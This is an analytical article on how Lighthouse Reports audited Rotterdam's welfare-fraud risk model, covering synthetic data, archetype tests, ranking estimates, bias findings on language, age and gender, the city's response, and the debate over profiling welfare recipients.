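Changing a person's district took similar care because the city had split a single district field into nine, each with a 1 for people who lived in that district and a 0 for everyone else. To move someone from Charlois to Delfshaven, the reporters had to change the Charlois field to 0 and the Delfshaven field to 1. The model has no safeguard against impossible records. Sam Lavigne's page about the public interface, *rotterdam risk scores*, includes a long sentence that, read literally, describes a person who lives in Charlois, Noord and Prins Alexander at the same time and ends in a risk score of 0.6661.

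The dependencies ruled out contradictory records but still allowed unlikely ones. Lighthouse Reports gives the example of someone over 60 with a young child. The model's scores for such people are little more than guesses, but they still count towards the averages. Lighthouse Reports does not say how many of these records there were. This problem does not affect the comparison of real men and women.

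### Artificial people as a second check

The reporters were testing the model on the same records the city had used to train it. Models often fit their training data more closely than new data, so the results might have held only for those 12,707 people. To check, the reporters generated synthetic data with a method called a Gaussian copula.

A Gaussian copula reproduces how the values of each variable are distributed and how strongly the variables are related. The software first replaces each value with its position among all the values, so someone older than 90 percent of the others gets 0.90 for age. It converts this position to the corresponding point on a bell curve, here 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and then measures the correlations between the converted variables. To create an artificial person, it draws a random set of points with those correlations and converts each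 point back into an age, a number of children and so on. If older people in the real data have more adult children, older people in the artificial data will too.

The synthetic data does not preserve more intricate patterns, such as a relationship between two variables that exists only among women in one district. With so many variables, the software did not reproduce all the simple correlations perfectly either. The overall quality score was 85.58 percent, which measures how closely the synthetic data statistically resembles the real data, not the share of artificial people who are realistic. The reporters had built the dependencies between variables into the process. The generated records followed all but one of these, and the reporters discarded the 137 rows that broke it.

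They ran every test on both datasets and reported the results from the training data unless the two differed. The results differed for gender. Among the artificial people, men were slightly more likely than women to score above the threshold, while among the real people in the training data, women were more likely to. But in the edited copies, being female raised scores in both datasets. The evidence that the model raised scores for being female is therefore stronger than the evidence that women as a group were more likely to be flagged.

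The synthetic data could not correct for how the city had selected people, because the copula was fitted to the same records. People aged 15 to 25 make up only 1.1 percent of the published synthetic set, according to *The Mathematical Validation of AI*. A result that appears in both datasets probably does not depend on quirks of particular records, but it may not hold for all 30,000 welfare recipients.

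### Archetypes

Testing one variable at a time reveals little about how variables work together. For instance, having children might raise a woman's score more than a man's. Testing every combination is impossible, because even if all 315 variables were yes-or-no questions, the number of combinations would have 95 digits.

The reporters constructed archetypes, hypothetical welfare recipients who combined several characteristics. They based these on more than a dozen interviews with people who had been investigated, and on the single-variable tests, which showed what raised scores. According to the Pulitzer Center account, the test results also guided the interviews. After single mothers with a migration background scored especially high, three reporters spent weeks attending informal mothers' groups in the city.

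One archetype, Sara, is a single mother with money problems, defined by her gender, children, relationship history and finances. Another, Yusef, is a migrant defined by his language skills, living conditions and caseworkers' comments. The reporters also looked for input variables that tended to occur together. For example, caseworkers often expected people who had not passed the language requirement to take a long time to find a job, so the reporters included this expectation in Yusef's profile.

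The reporters then made a copy of the dataset for every combination of an archetype's characteristics. Four characteristics with two options each would require 16 copies. They compared the average scores as they switched on one characteristic after another, to see what each added when combined with the others.

The archetypes predictably scored high, because the reporters built them from characteristics they already knew raised scores. The tests are more informative about how much those characteristics raised scores together, and whether they reinforced one another. The percentages describe altered copies of the training data. In the Sara copy, everyone becomes a struggling single mother, including men in their sixties who live alone, so the share above the threshold is not the share of Rotterdam's real single mothers whom the model flagged.

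### Turning a score into a rank

Rotterdam worked from a ranked list, so a person's chance of being investigated depended on how many others scored higher. To estimate where Sara or Yusef would have ranked, the reporters started with a single imaginary recipient instead of a whole dataset. They gave this person the most common value in the training data for each variable, adjusted where necessary to respect the dependencies between variables. They then added the archetype's characteristics in different combinations and calculated the scores. The starting point is somewhat artificial, because someone with the most common value for all 315 variables may not exist.

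The reporters did not have the city's list, but the city had told them the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They randomly generated 30,000 scores from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with that mean and standard deviation, and placed the archetypes among them.

Suppose the mean score was 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.15 (both figures are invented). About 4,760 people would then rank above someone with a score of 0.55, and only about 680 above someone with 0.70. The city usually investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year, so only the person with 0.70 would be a likely candidate. Changing a record from male to female raised the score by about 0.02 on average, which would move a person at 0.70 up by nearly 200 places.

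The accuracy of these ranks depends on whether the real scores followed a bell curve. The model's scores could not go below 0 or above 1, and the method does not guarantee that they followed a bell curve. Two sets of scores can have the same mean and standard deviation but differ greatly among the highest scores, from which the city chose whom to investigate.

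## What the tests found and how the findings were received

When Lighthouse Reports changed one characteristic and held everything else fixed, being young or having poor Dutch language skills raised risk scores markedly. Changing gender or parenthood had much smaller effects, although actual parents were far more likely than non-parents to exceed the high-risk threshold.

The table separates results for real people in the training data from results for edited copies of their records. A factor of 1.7 means the model flagged 17 percent of the group.

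| Characteristic | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch on all language variables | Edited copies | 2.22 times as likely to exceed the threshold as with strong Dutch |
| Dutch requirement not passed | Real people | Almost twice as likely as people who had passed |
| Dutch requirement not passed | Edited copies | More than 1.5 times as likely as with a pass 720 days earlier |
| Age | Edited copies | Average score between 0.45 (old) and 0.559 (young) |
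| Parent | Real people | Factor of 1.7 |
| Parent of one child | Edited copies | Factor of 1.09 |
| Financial problems | Real people | Factor of 1.7 |
| Female | Real people | Average score 0.01 higher than men's |
| Female | Edited copies | Average score almost 0.02 higher; factor of 1.13, against 0.90 for men |

### Language and age

The penalty for poor Dutch was even larger in the synthetic data. The Dutch requirement had the most influence of the separate language variables. The two results for this requirement use different comparison groups, but the second holds everything else fixed, so much of the gap must come from the requirement.

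The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent body that advises the government, considers it indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high-risk because of their language. Dutch skill is an imperfect proxy for origin, since an American in Rotterdam may also speak no Dutch, but few Western migrants receive welfare. Nationally, people with a non-Western migration background make up 51 percent of those on municipal benefits, and people with a Western one make up 9 percent. Rotterdam refused to give the reporters its own figures.

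The results for individual languages are less uniform. People who spoke a language besides Dutch exceeded the threshold at 1.4 times the overall rate. An unusually large share of people with the unexplained language code 0 also exceeded it. Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, exceeded it less often than average, so the model did not disadvantage every group with a migration background.

Age had a much stronger effect than gender. The reporters set everyone's age to a series of values ten years apart, and the average score varied by 0.109, more than five times the gap between the male and female copies. Scores fell as age rose, both in the copies and among real people. The training data included very few people under 27, so the scores of the youngest recipients are the least reliable part of this result.

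### Parents, money problems and gender

The model flagged 17 percent of actual parents, but 10.9 percent of all records when each was edited to show one child. Parents also differ from other people in ways that the model scored separately, such as having been in a relationship. The edited records kept each person's own relationship history, so they did not reflect this part of the difference.

A real parent received the whole penalty, whichever variables caused it. The cause matters more to anyone trying to repair the model, because deleting the fields about children would probably have left most of the penalty in place.

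The factor of 1.7 for financial problems is based only on real people. Those with financial problems were more than twice as likely to exceed the threshold as those without, but other differences between the groups could explain some of that gap.

With gender, the other characteristics worked in the opposite direction and cancelled about half the effect of being female. A small change in either effect could therefore reverse the gap between real men and women. This probably explains why men were slightly more likely to exceed the threshold in the synthetic data, where the correlations differed a little from the real ones. A slightly larger advantage for women on the other variables would have been enough to reverse the gap.

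### The archetypes

For the first archetype, the struggling mother, the reporters began with gender and children. Being female added 0.022 to the average score of people without children and 0.018 to that of parents. Having children raised women's scores slightly less than men's, so the two characteristics did not reinforce each other.

The reporters then varied the mother's finances and relationship history. Being single made little difference to the score, but the length of the current or most recent relationship mattered. A woman with children, a two-year relationship and 500 days of financial difficulties had the highest average score. Mothers with financial difficulties were almost three times as likely to exceed the threshold as men with the opposite characteristics. When the reporters also set the age to 28, more than 28 percent of the records exceeded the threshold.

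The migrant worker was an Arabic-speaking man with three roommates in Delfshaven, a district where nearly 70 percent of residents have a migration background. Adding poor results on the language variables put 15.44 percent of the records above the threshold. People with weak Dutch were also less likely to have caseworkers' comments on file under headings such as "attitude". Leaving those fields empty raised that share to just over 16 percent.

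Combining the two archetypes produced the largest gap. When the reporters changed every record to describe a migrant mother, more than 26 percent exceeded the threshold, over five times the share when every record described a single Dutch man. At the lower threshold that the reporters estimated for the city's whole welfare population, nearly half of the migrant-mother records counted as high risk, though the ratio between migrant mothers and single Dutch men would probably be smaller.

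### Sara and Yusef on the list

WIRED turned the archetypes into two characters, Sara and Yusef, and showed how each would move up the city's risk ranking. Both start as a typical 30-year-old man ranked 16,815 out of 30,000, where a higher number means a higher risk. The highest-risk tenth begins at 27,000.

The last column of the table shows the published places converted back into scores, in standard deviations, using the bell curve behind the reporters' simulated list.

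| Change to the record | Places gained | New place | Rise in score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sara** | | | |
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 | 0.41 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 | 0.22 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 | 0.45 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 | 0.48 |
| **Yusef** | | | |
| Migrant who speaks Arabic and not Dutch | 3,396 | 20,211 | 0.30 |
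| Roommates in a mostly migrant neighbourhood | 5,245 | 25,456 | 0.58 |
| Caseworker doubts he will find a job | 3,290 | 28,746 | 0.70 |

Only the last change moves Sara high enough in the ranking that she might have been investigated. It puts her at place 28,717, with 1,283 people above her. The city usually investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year, so she would have been a borderline case. Yusef ends up 29 places higher.

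The number of places gained in the ranking is a poor guide to how much each characteristic mattered. Most people's scores are near the middle of a bell curve, so a small rise there moves a person past thousands of others, while the same rise near the top moves them past only hundreds. Sara's money problems moved her up the fewest places but raised her score the most. Yusef's language and his caseworker's doubts moved him up almost the same number of places, though the doubts added more than twice as much to his score.

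The number of places each characteristic moves Sara therefore depends on the order in which they are added. If her money problems had come first and added the same amount to her score, they would have moved her about 5,300 places instead of 1,959. Being female, if added last, would have moved her about 1,600 places instead of 4,542. Her final place would be the same in either order because her complete record would be the same.

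The same changes could have had a larger or smaller effect on someone else's score. Because of his age, a typical man of 60 would probably have started much further down the list and might not have reached the top tenth even after all four changes.

WIRED also reports that Sara is nearly three times as likely to be flagged as the average man. The figure in the methodology compares struggling mothers with men who have the opposite characteristics. That combination scored lowest in the test, so the gap with an average man would be smaller.

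### The city's response

Rotterdam accepted the overall finding of bias. It told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had led to similar conclusions and that the model could never be completely free of bias. De Rotte told WIRED that the city had never run the bias script in its code, but had run similar tests and found that some groups were over-represented among the people with the highest scores.

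The city removed some proxies but kept using the model. It says it changed the selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. WIRED contrasts this with Moti's assurance in 2021 that there was no bias. The city also concluded that the Dutch-language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. Accenture called what it had delivered a "startup model".

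The city declined to share investigation results broken down by group, which could have shown whether high-scoring groups broke the rules more often. Even if they did, that would not show that they were more dishonest. The city says that many violations arise because recipients must report small changes immediately, through a process that many do not understand. People with poor Dutch may well make more such mistakes. Julia Dressel, an expert on technology in criminal justice, told WIRED that the model turned these mistakes into an association between poor Dutch and fraud.

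In 2023 the city was working on a replacement that it said would be easy to explain and "without any appearance of bias", but it would not share details. It is unclear whether the city finished it. The Algorithm Register's *Support and Automatic Income Settlement Assistance (OIB-AIV)* (2025) describes another welfare algorithm, which Rotterdam has used since September 2025. It helps to deduct other income from a person's benefit rather than choose whom to investigate. A new city-wide policy on algorithms, set out by Versteeg (2025) in *Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028*, followed that October.

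### Should a city profile welfare recipients at all?

Tamilla Abdul-Aliyeva of Amnesty International objects to the variables themselves. She argued to WIRED that using a variable like the caseworkers' subjective judgements to select people is enough to establish discrimination, even if it does not raise anyone's score. If she is right, it hardly matters whether being female added 0.02 or 0.002 to a score, and equal flagging rates would not have made the model acceptable.

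The committee convened by Algorithm Audit (El Aazani and colleagues) disagrees and would allow algorithmic profiling under strict conditions. A city would have to combine it with random checks and profiles drawn up by experts, change the selection criteria regularly and be able to explain to each person why it chose them. The committee considers Rotterdam's model too complex to explain in this way and recommends simpler methods such as logistic regression, which gives each variable a fixed weight. Its members included staff of two ombudsman's offices, an alderman from Tilburg and two academics. Rotterdam had not asked for the committee's advice, which is not binding.

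The committee judged 17 of the variables and accepted six:

- age
- missed appointments
- reminders to hand in information
- participation in a programme leading to work
- living arrangements
- the rule that lowers benefits for adults who share a home

It rejected gender, number of children, postcode or district, low literacy, ADHD, visits to a psychologist, work sector, type of contact with the city, reason for an appointment, assertiveness and professional appearance.

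These judgements depend on what happens to the people selected. Low literacy, for example, may well indicate a risk of mistakes on forms. The committee sees room for using it to find people who need help, but not to choose people for a stressful check. It assumed that re-examinations were in practice closer to strict checks than to offers of help. Abdul-Aliyeva's objection also concerns selection for investigation, so the two disagree most about variables such as age, which the committee would allow even for choosing whom to investigate.

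The committee makes a weak case for using age. It notes that cities already exempt people above pension age from re-examination. That is a reason to leave pensioners off the list, but it does not explain why a 30-year-old should rank above a 50-year-old. Age also had one of the largest effects in the reporters' tests, and having roommates helped move Yusef up the list. A model that used only the six accepted variables could therefore still single out young people and people in shared housing.

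A third position is that the city could have recognised the problem before it used the model. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) trace the variables about language, family and relationships to older ideas in Dutch welfare policy about who deserves support. They argue that auditors should examine such categories and their history before a system goes into use. Such a review would have spared recipients years of investigations, and it requires no access to a model file. But a list of variables does not show the size or direction of their effects. It would not have revealed that being single hardly mattered, or that Turkish speakers would exceed the threshold less often than average.

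### Attempts to reduce the bias

*The Mathematical Validation of AI*, a bachelor's thesis in applied mathematics that Cato Versluis defended at Delft on 29 August 2025, used the published materials to test whether changes to the data could make such a model fairer. Versluis trained new gradient boosting machines on 12,645 synthetic records, without trying to reproduce Rotterdam's exact model, and measured how far the share of each of 13 archetypes in the top tenth exceeded 10 percent.

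In one version, Versluis gave less weight to records with unusual combinations of values. In two others she removed variables. The 156-variable version left out all yes-or-no variables, among others, and the 58-variable version also left out those most strongly associated with the archetypes' high scores. The figures are percentage points above 10 percent:

| Version | Combined archetype | Migrant worker, all language variables | Migrant worker, no caseworker comments |
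|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Reweighted | 6.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 156 variables | 14.3 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| 58 variables | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The thesis concludes that reweighting was the most effective approach, but for these archetypes it made almost no difference, and two of the three figures rose slightly. Reweighting looks successful mainly in comparison with the 156-variable version, which was much worse than the original. That version's failure is the more useful result, because it shows that deleting sensitive variables does not guarantee a fairer model. The yes-or-no variables it left out included the fields for living in Delfshaven and other districts, yet removing them, along with the other changes, greatly increased the migrant archetypes' share of high scores. The evidence is limited because some archetypes had very few matching records. Without labels, the thesis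 also could not show whether any version had become better or worse at finding violations.

### What outcome data made possible in Amsterdam

Lighthouse Reports had access to outcomes in a later audit of a model that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city ran the reporters' tests on its own data and told them how many people in each group the model had flagged and how many of those had warranted investigation. The reporters could therefore compare the model's errors across groups.

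The first version of Amsterdam's model flagged 53 percent of applicants without Dutch nationality and 35 percent of Dutch applicants. Among people whose applications did not warrant investigation, it wrongly flagged 44 percent of the non-Dutch and 26 percent of the Dutch. But of the applicants it flagged, 33 percent of the non-Dutch and 40 percent of the Dutch were flagged wrongly. The model was therefore biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first two measures and against Dutch applicants on the third.

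For Rotterdam, the reporters could calculate only the first of these measures. The Amsterdam arrangement resembled the "basement" tests that Rotterdam had offered and then withdrawn. It required the reporters to trust figures they could not check, and Amsterdam could not fully reproduce some of its own results.
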